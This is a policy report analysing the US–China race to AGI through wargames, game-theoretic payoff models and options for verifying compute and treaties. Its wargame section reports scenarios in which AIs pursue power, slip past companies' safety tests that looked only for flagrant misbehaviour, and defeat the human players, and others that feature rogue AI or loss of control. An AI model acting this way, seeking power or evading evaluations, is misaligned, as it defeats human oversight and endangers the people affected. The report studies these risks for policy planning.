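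Once the players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing about this danger in place before any crisis began. The change fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a large enough shared risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But the players learned of the shared danger from a briefing they had no reason to doubt. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous, and the committee splits over it.

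Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that players needed other countries' help to manage models that crossed borders, but negotiations moved too slowly during the crisis. Governments in the exercises also had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share.

The RAND scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) bears less directly on the race. Its ten exercises, with 119 participants, concerned an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic while states and other groups hurry to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and a treaty on AI development would help only with restricting models.

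### Intelligence Rising

Nobody plays China in the RAND exercises. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, one team plays China, one plays the United States, and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

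All teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. On each turn a team can take two policy actions that it invents and must also divide its effort among lines of AI research. It may keep either choice secret. The research follows two tracks, one for language and models of the world and one for AIs that learn by acting in ever more complex environments, and both end in "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level in the game. Teams also have a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The rules set victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everyone loses.

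Gruetzemacher and colleagues use words such as "generally" and "usually" to describe how often players raced or cooperated. The technology companies generally raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Companies tended to side with their own country, which produced an American bloc and a Chinese one. Spying was widespread, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception.

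Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. This supports MAIM's forecast that a rival would attack rather than let the leader win. The argument for MAIM also depends on a leader holding back when it foresees an attack, which the games do not support because the leader went ahead anyway. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly reply that the games were played before they published their proposal, and that players who had agreed on red lines and an escalation ladder might have behaved differently.

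Teams also often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no team took everything. A real close race might go this way, but the result might equally come from the game's design, because a facilitator who wants four teams involved until the end has a reason to keep them close.

Running the game made the facilitators much more worried that fear of AI could start a war between the great powers. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese "win", especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see guarantees of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. Such guarantees would make restraint less risky, but they would be as hard to enforce as the promise in Aschenbrenner's offer to China.

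### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project's wargames go closest to superintelligence, and about 25 of them informed *AI 2027*. Players act as governments, frontier companies and the AI safety community, and one person plays the AIs. One participant has described two sessions that differed mainly in which government wanted to stop. That comparison makes the account useful, although it is one player's anecdote.

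In the first session, the American government was more competent and more afraid of AI than its player expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, much like the opening of Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second session, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the one that was competent and afraid of AI, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. Those playing the other human roles mostly behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

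The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. When the United States leads, it can win the race if talks fail, so China would accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first session China made a counter-proposal, but even an economic partner like Brazil would not support it for fear of opposing Washington. When China sought the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear losing control. The race ending of *AI 2027* contains the same deadlock.

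Other explanations are possible. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in the second session by pressing for a deal early. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals from a range that includes both aligned and misaligned goals, so an unlucky draw could make any session harder for the humans. In the second session, the AIs wanted power but kept to some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour.

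In the second session, sabotage also made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Missile strikes destroyed much of the world's compute, so each month's production became a larger share of what remained. For example, if the factories add 5% to the world's compute each month and strikes destroy 80% of the existing stock, a month's production equals 25% of what survives. A strike meant to stop a race could thus give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

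### What the results are evidence of

The exercises differ most in who decides what China does.

| Exercise | Who plays | Who decides China's moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency | An American committee | The scenario's writers |
| Intelligence Rising | Two states and two companies | A team of players, usually two or three people |
| AI Futures Project, "Optimal China" session | Governments, companies, the safety community and the AIs | A player whose government has assigned fears |
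| CSIS's *Red Kraken* | A bipartisan American group | An AI agent |

When all the players represent Washington, the script sets China's payoffs. Two Moonshots can therefore show how Americans react to a Chinese sprint, but not whether China would begin one or would call off the sprint in return for an American pause. Players who propose an entente can't learn from the game whether Beijing would have accepted.

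Using an AI to play China replaces one assumption about how China would behave with another. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a cyber exercise with members of two congressional committees in July 2026. CSIS trained the agent that played China on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations (*Red Kraken*). Such an agent might imitate Chinese hacking well, but past hacking is much weaker evidence of whether Chinese leaders would keep an agreement on AGI. An agent that has learned mainly from attacks may also be too ready to attack.

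Human players aren't necessarily better stand-ins. None of the in-person games of Intelligence Rising took place in China, and 21 of the 43 were in Britain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that China was generally more consistent and rational in the games than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk. One reason is that elections kept interrupting American strategy, which could happen in reality too. But the people playing China came mostly from circles already interested in AI risk, and their choices may have reflected what they themselves would do in Beijing's place.

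The same problem affects the American roles less. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in a single run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Former officials know how a real committee argues, but they still make their choices in two hours, with no career or country at stake. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Playing the leader of a foreign one-party state is presumably harder.

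A game's rules can also encourage racing. Rewarding a team for reaching advanced AI first gives it an incentive that a real government may not have, while a condition under which everyone loses discourages racing. Intelligence Rising has individual victories and shared defeats, so how hard its players race depends partly on how the designers balanced the two. The game is mainly a teaching tool, meant partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The three facilitators who drew the lessons also helped design the game, decided what players' actions achieved, and wrote the paper. They say they pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally.

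Nor are 43 games 43 independent trials. The facilitators exchanged lessons after their sessions, found most of their players by word of mouth and used much the same rules throughout. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

*effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

With a modest correlation of 0.2 between games, the 43 games provide as much information as fewer than five independent ones, and adding more games of the same kind would never raise that figure above five. Another weakness is that the findings rely partly on memory, because facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games.

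RAND's runs share scripts and staff in the same way. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are normal for the method, which RAND borrowed from its older studies of nuclear proliferation. In RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, players went through a crisis between the United States and Iran six times, "in evolving versions". Revising a scenario makes it more useful for planning but makes its runs harder to compare.

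*AI 2027* drew on the AI Futures Project's exercises, and the people who wrote it also design exercises. This creates a circularity problem, because if players keep producing stories like *AI 2027*, the scenario may be realistic or the players may be starting from its assumptions.

Wargames are much better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is. A single session can show that a plan can't cope with an obvious countermove, or that a committee needs information no agency collects. In Two Moonshots, players with the same briefing recommended opposite policies towards China, so news of a Chinese sprint doesn't by itself determine what Americans would want to do. But the proportion of players who favoured racing would be weak evidence of how likely a president is to do so.

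### A wargame that would reveal the players' rankings

To find out which game players think they are in, organizers have to ask about situations that never arise in the story. Before learning what China has done, each American player could privately write down what they would do if inspectors were certain that China was racing, if they thought it equally likely to be racing or restraining itself, if they were 90% sure it had stopped, and if they were certain it had stopped. Each player would also say whether the United States should sign a halt that both countries were sure to obey, if the alternative was that both would race. The Chinese team would answer the same questions about the United States.

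| Choice as confidence in the rival's restraint rises | Joint halt that is sure to hold | Game the player is in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Races throughout | Signs | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Races throughout | Refuses | Deadlock |
| Switches from racing to restraint | Signs | Assurance |
| Switches from restraint to racing | Signs | Chicken |
| Restrains throughout | Signs | Harmony |

In an assurance game, the point at which a player switches gives an estimate of the confidence the player needs, which is *a / (a + b)* in Katzke and Futerman's argument. Answers from experienced officials would give a better estimate than invented payoffs can, and so a better idea of how good inspections would have to be.

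Each team should also guess the other's answers. If both teams would show restraint when sure that the other will, but neither expects the other to reciprocate, they are in Plous's perceptual dilemma. The facilitator could then reveal the true answers and see whether the teams reach an agreement.

The answers mean little unless stopping is a real move, with advantages and disadvantages that players can judge for themselves. A rule that the first team to reach AGI wins would make stopping a losing move from the start. Intelligence Rising's secret, simultaneous moves would suit this kind of game because they let a team cheat on an agreement without the other team knowing. Designers could then compare what players wrote with what they did when they could cheat.

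They could also vary one feature at a time and randomly assign groups to versions. For example, the United States might be two months ahead in half the groups and two years ahead in the other half. If a long lead turns a prisoner's dilemma into deadlock, fewer players in the two-year groups should sign the halt. Random assignment helps with the problem of similar runs, since a facilitator who ran both versions would tend to bias them in the same direction, but it doesn't make the players more like officials. The "Optimal China" comparison would be much stronger if many groups had played each version and the AIs had the same goals in both.

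Americans usually play the Beijing team and have to guess what Chinese leaders want. People who have worked in the Chinese government or studied it closely would make a better team, and Chinese institutions could run the same exercise with their own players. Either approach would show whether informed players rank the outcomes differently from the Americans, though neither would reveal what the General Secretary wants.

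Two Moonshots could test part of this with little extra work. In its first turn, the United States looks likely to fall behind, and in its second, an American company looks as if it has won. RAND's facilitators already ask players at the end to reconsider their first response. If players also ranked the four outcomes after each turn, RAND could see how many who wanted an entente when China seemed to be sprinting still wanted one when their own side seemed ahead.

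## Which payoffs produce which game

A state's ranking of the four outcomes shows which game it thinks it is in, but not why. The ranking depends on how much the state values winning, how much it fears losing and how dangerous it thinks a race would be. Small changes in any of these can move a state from one game to another. The following example shows how, using numbers made up for this report.

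### One example, four games

Two states each value winning the race to superintelligence at 10, losing it at −10 and a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, at −100. A disaster harms both states equally, whoever causes it. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. Let *p* now stand for the chance of disaster if one state races, and *q* for the chance if both do. A state that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs are

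*race alone = 10(1 − p) − 100p*

*restrain alone = −10(1 − p) − 100p*

*joint race = −100q*

The last formula has no term for winning or losing because equal chances of 10 and −10 cancel out.

When *p* and *q* are both 5%, a state that races alone gets 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and a state that restrains alone gets −9.5 − 5 = −14.5. Each gets −5 if both race and 0 if both restrain. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

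If both chances rise to 15%, the game becomes one of assurance. Racing alone then pays 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, which is worse than joint restraint. But a state would still race against a rival that was racing, because a joint race pays −15 and restraining alone pays −8.5 − 15 = −23.5.

If *p* returns to 5% but *q* rises to 25%, because two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, the payoff is again 4.5 for racing alone but −25 for a joint race. A state that is sure its rival will race does better to give way, for a payoff of −14.5, which makes the game chicken.

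Finally, if both chances return to 5% and one state expects to win 90% of the joint races that avoid disaster, a joint race is worth 0.95 × (9 − 1) − 5 = 2.6 to that state. It prefers this to joint restraint, so it has deadlock preferences. Its rival gets 0.95 × (1 − 9) − 5 = −12.6 from the same race and still has prisoner's dilemma preferences.

| Assumption | Race alone | Joint restraint | Joint race | Restrain alone | Game |
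| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* and *q* both 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −5 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *p* and *q* both 15% | −6.5 | 0 | −15 | −23.5 | Assurance |
| *p* 5%, *q* 25% | 4.5 | 0 | −25 | −14.5 | Chicken |
| Both 5%, with a 90% chance of winning | 4.5 | 0 | 2.6 | −14.5 | Deadlock, for the leader |

The formulas also give the thresholds between games. Racing alone beats joint restraint as long as *p* is below 1/11 (about 9.1%). Joining a race beats staying out of it as long as *q* is below 0.1 + 0.9*p*, which is 14.5% when *p* is 5%. If *p* and *q* are equal, *q* is always below this limit, so chicken is possible only if the second racer adds to the danger. If *p* is 15% and *q* is 25%, each state restrains whatever the other does, so the game is harmony. At a 5% risk, a leader's preferences become those of deadlock once its chance of winning a safe joint race exceeds about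 76%.

### How bad a disaster has to be

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses payoffs with the same structure as the first two rows. Winning is as good as losing is bad, the two sides have equal chances, and nothing happens if neither builds. The chance of doom depends only on whether the winner can control its AI, so a second racer doesn't add to it. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss in a disaster, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes

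*W / (W + D)*

The crossover is at 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but people who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought restraint made sense only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. By the formula, the crossover is 50% only if disaster is just as bad as winning is good.

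The essay compares racing for AI to using nuclear weapons rather than to building them. In its example, a country loses 1 by building a bomb but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival, so each side builds one regardless of what the other does. Using the bomb, however, brings retaliation. A side that strikes first loses 2, a side that waits and is struck loses 5, and each side loses 4 if both strike, so each holds fire if it expects the other to. A superintelligence that escapes control also harms the country that built it, even if no enemy retaliates.

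How much a state fears losing doesn't affect the crossover, which compares racing alone with joint restraint, because the rival wins in neither case. But a state that fears losing more must be more confident that its rival will restrain before it does so itself. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, the confidence needed is *a / (a + b)*, where *a* is how much worse restraining alone is than a joint race, and *b* is how much better joint restraint is than racing alone. In the example with a 15% risk, *a* is 8.5 and *b* is 6.5, so a state needs to be 57% sure. If the penalty for losing is 50 instead of 10, *a* rises to 25.5 and the confidence needed rises to 80%. The game is assurance in both cases, but Ash's worry makes a treaty harder to reach.

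Just past the crossover, a state must also be very confident that its rival will hold back. The essay says that a 10% chance of doom is enough for an agreement if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. But at exactly 10%, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent between racing and restraint, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. At a 20% chance of doom, being 44% sure of the rival's restraint is enough. So the essay shows when a treaty could be stable, but a government near the crossover would need almost perfect inspections.

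Most of the remaining disagreement is about the ratio of *D* to *W*. The essay calls nine a conservative figure, since doom means losing control of the future and probably extinction. It also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. But both run companies, and neither would decide whether the United States signed a treaty. A commenter pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as his own chance to escape ageing and death, which would make winning worth far more to him. The author replied that government leaders aren't thinking in those terms, though heads of AI companies might be.

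### RAND's model of a shared cost

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham and colleagues model each country as choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country is certain to build AGI whatever they choose, so stopping the race isn't an option. The countries choose at the same time, with the same information and view of the risks.

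The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller but still positive payoff, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Both countries pay a cost *c* if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse of AI, loss of control and conflict between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are

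| Its choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | *(A + B) / 2* | *xA + (1 − x)B − c* |
| Accelerate | *(1 − x)A + xB − c* | *(A + B) / 2 − c* |

Accelerating is the better choice against a cautious rival when

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

The left side is the increase in the chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this product exceeds *c*. When *c* is larger, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and it has the assurance ranking.

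For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3, so the left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If *c* is 1, accelerating alone yields 6.6 and joint caution yields 6, so each country accelerates. If *c* is 2, accelerating alone yields only 5.6, so joint caution is stable. Since *x* cannot be negative, the left side is at most half of *A − B*. A shared cost greater than half of *A − B* therefore always produces an assurance game, however much speed helps.

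The payoffs rule out both chicken and deadlock. Once its rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its odds. Joint acceleration leaves the odds even but adds *c*, so neither country prefers it to joint caution. Abraham and colleagues discuss chicken in an appendix and dismiss the conditions for it as unrealistic. On their payoffs, it would require *c* to be negative, which would mean that reckless development helped everyone. If a second accelerating country made disaster more likely, as in the third row of the opening example, chicken would be possible without a negative *c*. Abraham and colleagues mention this change as an extension but don't work it out.

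In the repeated version, the two countries invest round after round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, each round also pays an interim return, such as the profits from ordinary AI products. Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps it. If *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, joint caution is stable when

*[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] × h / (1 − h) < interim return from joint caution − interim return from accelerating alone*

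When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the interim returns matter most. This discourages racing only if caution is more profitable in the meantime. If a country that accelerates alone sells better products, the right side is negative, and countries may race even when *c* exceeds the first-mover advantage.

The threat of punishment can help. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that cheats gets the high return from accelerating alone for one round, after which both get the return from a joint race. With the payoffs above and *c* at 1, suppose the interim return is 1 for joint caution, 1.5 for accelerating alone and 0.8 for a joint race. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, staying cautious is worth 2.01 more than cheating. At 50% the advantage shrinks to 0.05, and at 70% cheating is better.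 A country that expects AGI at any moment has little to fear from punishment, because AGI will probably arrive first. Cooperation that lasted for years while AGI seemed distant could therefore break down as AGI came close, even if neither country's preferences changed.

### Root's sequence from sabotage to shared risk

Root's June 2026 RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches cooperation only at the end of a series of games between the United States and China. Root begins with a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. The result resembles MAIM without the restraint that the threat of sabotage is meant to produce.

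Root next adds "wonder weapons", destabilising arms that an AGI breakthrough might produce. They raise the value of getting ahead, as a larger *A − B* does in the other RAND model. Root then repeats the game and adds the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. The possibility of preemption does so because a state that expects an attack has a reason to attack first. The effect of repetition is more surprising, since repeated play can support cooperation by letting states punish defection later. However, a wonder weapon or a first strike, like the surprise attack in Oye's example, would leave little room for later punishment.

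The last version adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These could create the conditions for cooperation. If a lone racer in the opening example ran a 3% risk of disaster each year, a three-year race would carry a total risk of 8.7%, just under the 9.1% crossover, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A four-year race would carry a risk of 11.5%, and the game would be assurance. A government that considered only each year's risk could miss this change.

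The cooperation Root has in mind supports nonproliferation, which is narrower than a halt. Two governments could agree to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else while continuing to race each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building warheads.

### When a pause is in each state's interest

Roussel and colleagues give the two states different chances of winning, so they can work out separately when a leader and a laggard would pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe harms both states by an amount *C*. Unlike some earlier models, theirs lets *C* exceed 1, so a catastrophe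 can be much worse than defeat.

Let *u* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let *B* measure how much racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × u − 1*

It pauses even though its rival is racing if

*C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × u − 1*

*B* is 0.15 divided by σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. The table applies these formulas to values of *W* and σ from their charts. In the last two rows, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

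| State | *W* | σ | Pauses if the rival pauses when *C* is at least | Pauses even if the rival races when *C* is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two equals | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either of two equals | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Either of two equals | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard | 1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The two equals in the first row both race if *C* is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption world. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, which is the Trust world. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which is the Safe Harmony world.

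A moratorium is harder to reach between the leader and the laggard in the last two rows. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking. This is the Subversion world. Once *C* passes 3.6, the laggard also pauses. A moratorium between these rivals therefore requires a catastrophe to be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, compared with 1.6 times for equals.

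*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the same researchers for general readers, says that a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff of racing turns negative. Under the formulas, the payoff of racing against a pausing rival only has to fall to the payoff of pausing. When the rivals are equal, pausing has a payoff of 0.5, and racing falls to about that level when *C* is 1.6.

In this model the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard, whereas in *AI 2027* the leader refuses a halt and the laggard asks for one. The difference comes from the model's formulas, in which the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, even when both pause, so somebody builds superintelligence in every outcome. A "moratorium" is therefore closer to careful joint development than to a halt, and the leader keeps its lead. By pausing alongside its rival, the leader gives up nothing and avoids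 a 15% risk. This also rules out deadlock, because the leader has the same odds of winning in a joint race as in a joint pause, but the race is more dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt favours a pause. This is difficult to accept, because somebody always succeeds in the model, so σ cannot represent failure. A higher σ makes the result depend more on luck and less on who is ahead or who cuts corners. The thresholds fall because racing then gains a player less.

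The 15% risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But that range is a share of researchers, so it doesn't establish a 15% risk. Changing the risk has mixed effects because the model ties danger to speed. Doubling it to 30% lowers the first threshold for equals from 1.6 to 0.6 but raises the second from 8.9 to about 21. A more reckless race makes a joint pause more attractive, but it also puts a side that pauses alone at a greater disadvantage.

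Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be moving towards the range where a moratorium is in their interest. They cite open letters, polls in which most Americans see AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not show how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against a victory, which is what *C* measures. Those leaders may also have come to value victory more highly over the same years. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

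### The assumptions that decide the result

| Model | Who bears a disaster | What joint restraint leads to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both, at the same cost whether one or both accelerate | One country builds AGI more safely | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance |
| Root | Both, once the last version adds shared risks | The highest economic growth | Sabotage, with cooperation possible once shared risk is included |
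| Roussel and colleagues | Both, if the winner raced | One country builds superintelligence safely | Racing, trust, harmony or subversion |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Both, if the winner loses control | Nobody builds it | Mainly prisoner's dilemma or assurance |

*The Selfish Moratorium* stresses that a disaster would harm the country that caused it as well as its rival, whereas a missile mainly harms the target. The harm to the country itself gives a lone racer a reason to stop, but the harm to its rival works against restraint. In the opening example with a 25% risk, a state gets −32.5 if it restrains alone and −25 in a joint race, so it races. If a disaster harmed only the country that built the AI, a state would get −7.5 from restraining alone, since it would be safe from its rival's accidents, and −12.5 from a joint race. Each state would then hold back whatever the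 other did. Because shared harm leaves a state in danger even if it stops, it makes joint restraint more valuable and restraint alone nearly useless.

A race that everyone expects to end badly can therefore still be rational for each participant. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, companies likewise race once the market passes a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dividing the same resources among more companies also shifts effort from safety to speed in that model, which raises the risk of doom. If states behave like these companies, *q* is higher than *p*, and chicken and harmony deserve more attention than they get in most of the models. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point in a reply to a comment. If a loser's AI could also cause doom, each side would prefer to pause at high levels of risk whatever the other did.

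Whether AGI will be built even under joint restraint matters mostly for the leader. In the opening example, joint restraint is worth 0 because it leaves the world as it is, and a leader with a 90% chance of winning prefers a joint race, worth 2.6. If joint restraint instead means slower development with a 2% risk of disaster, and the leader keeps its 90% chance, restraint is worth 0.98 × 8 − 2 = 5.84 to the leader. That is more than it gets from racing alone, so its game changes from deadlock to assurance. The follower gets −9.84 and is still in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that preserves the leader's advantage thus wins over a leader that would refuse a halt, but gives the follower a strong reason to cheat.

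Doubt that anyone can build AGI changes the game only when racing is expensive. Without that cost, if every attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, the values of winning, losing and disaster would all shrink in the same proportion, and their ranking would stay the same. With a cost of 1 for each state that races and a 5% risk of disaster, the prisoner's dilemma becomes assurance when the chance of success falls below 22%, and harmony when it falls below about 11%. As the first AGI comes to look achievable, two states could therefore move from harmony to a prisoner's dilemma even if their fear of disaster stayed the same.

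Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues and the August essay all give both sides the same estimate of the danger. Both research teams list differing beliefs as something future models should add. Under the opening numbers, if the United States puts the risk at 15% and China puts it at 5%, the United States has the preferences of an assurance game and China has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both then race, although the United States expects a payoff of −15. Evidence that raised China's estimate above 9.1% would make joint restraint stable, so the American government would gain by sharing what it knew about the dangers. But the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe a rival that would also gain if China slowed down and the United States did not.

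## Whether each side could see the other racing or cheating

In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, a "grim trigger" keeps both countries cautious only if each notices when the other accelerates. Deterrence and treaties also depend on detection. A government that threatens sabotage must find out early that its rival is nearing a dangerous threshold, and must know which building to attack. A government that has signed a treaty must know when the other side breaks the rules. It may have longer to find out, but it needs evidence that will convince other governments.

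### Data centres, chips and algorithms

Both would have to watch three things, and some are much easier to see than others.

| What to observe | Main ways to observe it | What an observer could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales records | Smaller sites and smuggled chips |
| What the chips are doing | Devices that record network traffic, inspectors with access to company logs | Forbidden research that looks like permitted work |
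| Advances in algorithms | Publications, spies, interviews, whistleblowers | An idea that only a few people know |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for starting verification with computing hardware. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so large projects are hard to hide.

Satellite images give only a rough measure of a data centre's capacity. The research group Epoch AI uses them to map American data centres and estimates each site's capacity from its cooling equipment. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. Sites that use less than 100 megawatts can escape notice, and together they could hold significant compute.

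### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, compute and data centres as signs of progress, when new algorithms, model designs and better use of data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than its American rivals and surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations. DeepSeek announced that model itself, and a secret project would give less warning.

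Arnold describes two kinds of error. American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and let China reach superintelligence unopposed. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Fear of the first error makes the second more likely, because a government that thinks it must not miss a breakthrough will act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this, and may strike first as a result.

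False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any three-month period that China has begun a forbidden intelligence recursion. Suppose also that American intelligence would detect 90% of real cases, but would raise a false alarm in 5% of the periods without one. About 73% of alarms would then be false. If a second, independent source were equally accurate, only 13% of the alarms raised by both would be false.

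Arnold thinks China could monitor the United States more easily than the United States could monitor China, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese counterintelligence faces few legal limits at home. But many Chinese companies publish their models. Spying is also dangerous, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that the danger comes from the race itself and that a recursion would leave time to act. They add that their proposal includes ways to improve visibility, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

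MAIM did not create the risk of false alarms, but its policy of sabotage makes them more dangerous. Even without that policy, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to superintelligence may speed up its own research. Under MAIM, the same mistake can lead it to attack a nuclear power. Starting with mild forms of sabotage reduces the danger, but only if the government believes it has time to escalate gradually. Inspections would help more by providing a second source of evidence, but they need the rival's consent.

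### What inspectors could check now

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress sits in large data centres owned by big companies. Governments could therefore start by declaring those sites and ignore laptops and small servers. The estimate is plausible while owners have little reason to hide their chips, but a state that expected a treaty might start moving some of them beforehand.

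Methods for checking what declared chips are doing are less advanced. Most near-term designs record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The owner declares what each job was, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether they get the same output. If they rerun one job in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching an owner who falsifies 1,000 jobs and a 99% chance of catching one who falsifies 5,000. Disguising a large training run as ordinary use would require falsifying far more than 5,000 jobs.

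*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a form of verification that existing data centres could add quickly, but one of its stated aims is to find out where researchers still disagree about the approach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) offers a way to collect the raw evidence. It leaves open whether a correctly declared job breaks the rules, and it does not cover undeclared clusters.

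Much of the equipment does not exist yet. The hardware firm Amodo Design graded 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's approach requires. According to a summary in *Fides*, an open-source test version of one of the tools, four tasks were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo Design asks governments and companies which claims they most want to check, because some tools can check only one claim. The think tank IFP recommends in its 2026 report that the United States coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre, along with test sites and prize competitions. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that some international agreements could be workable, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles.

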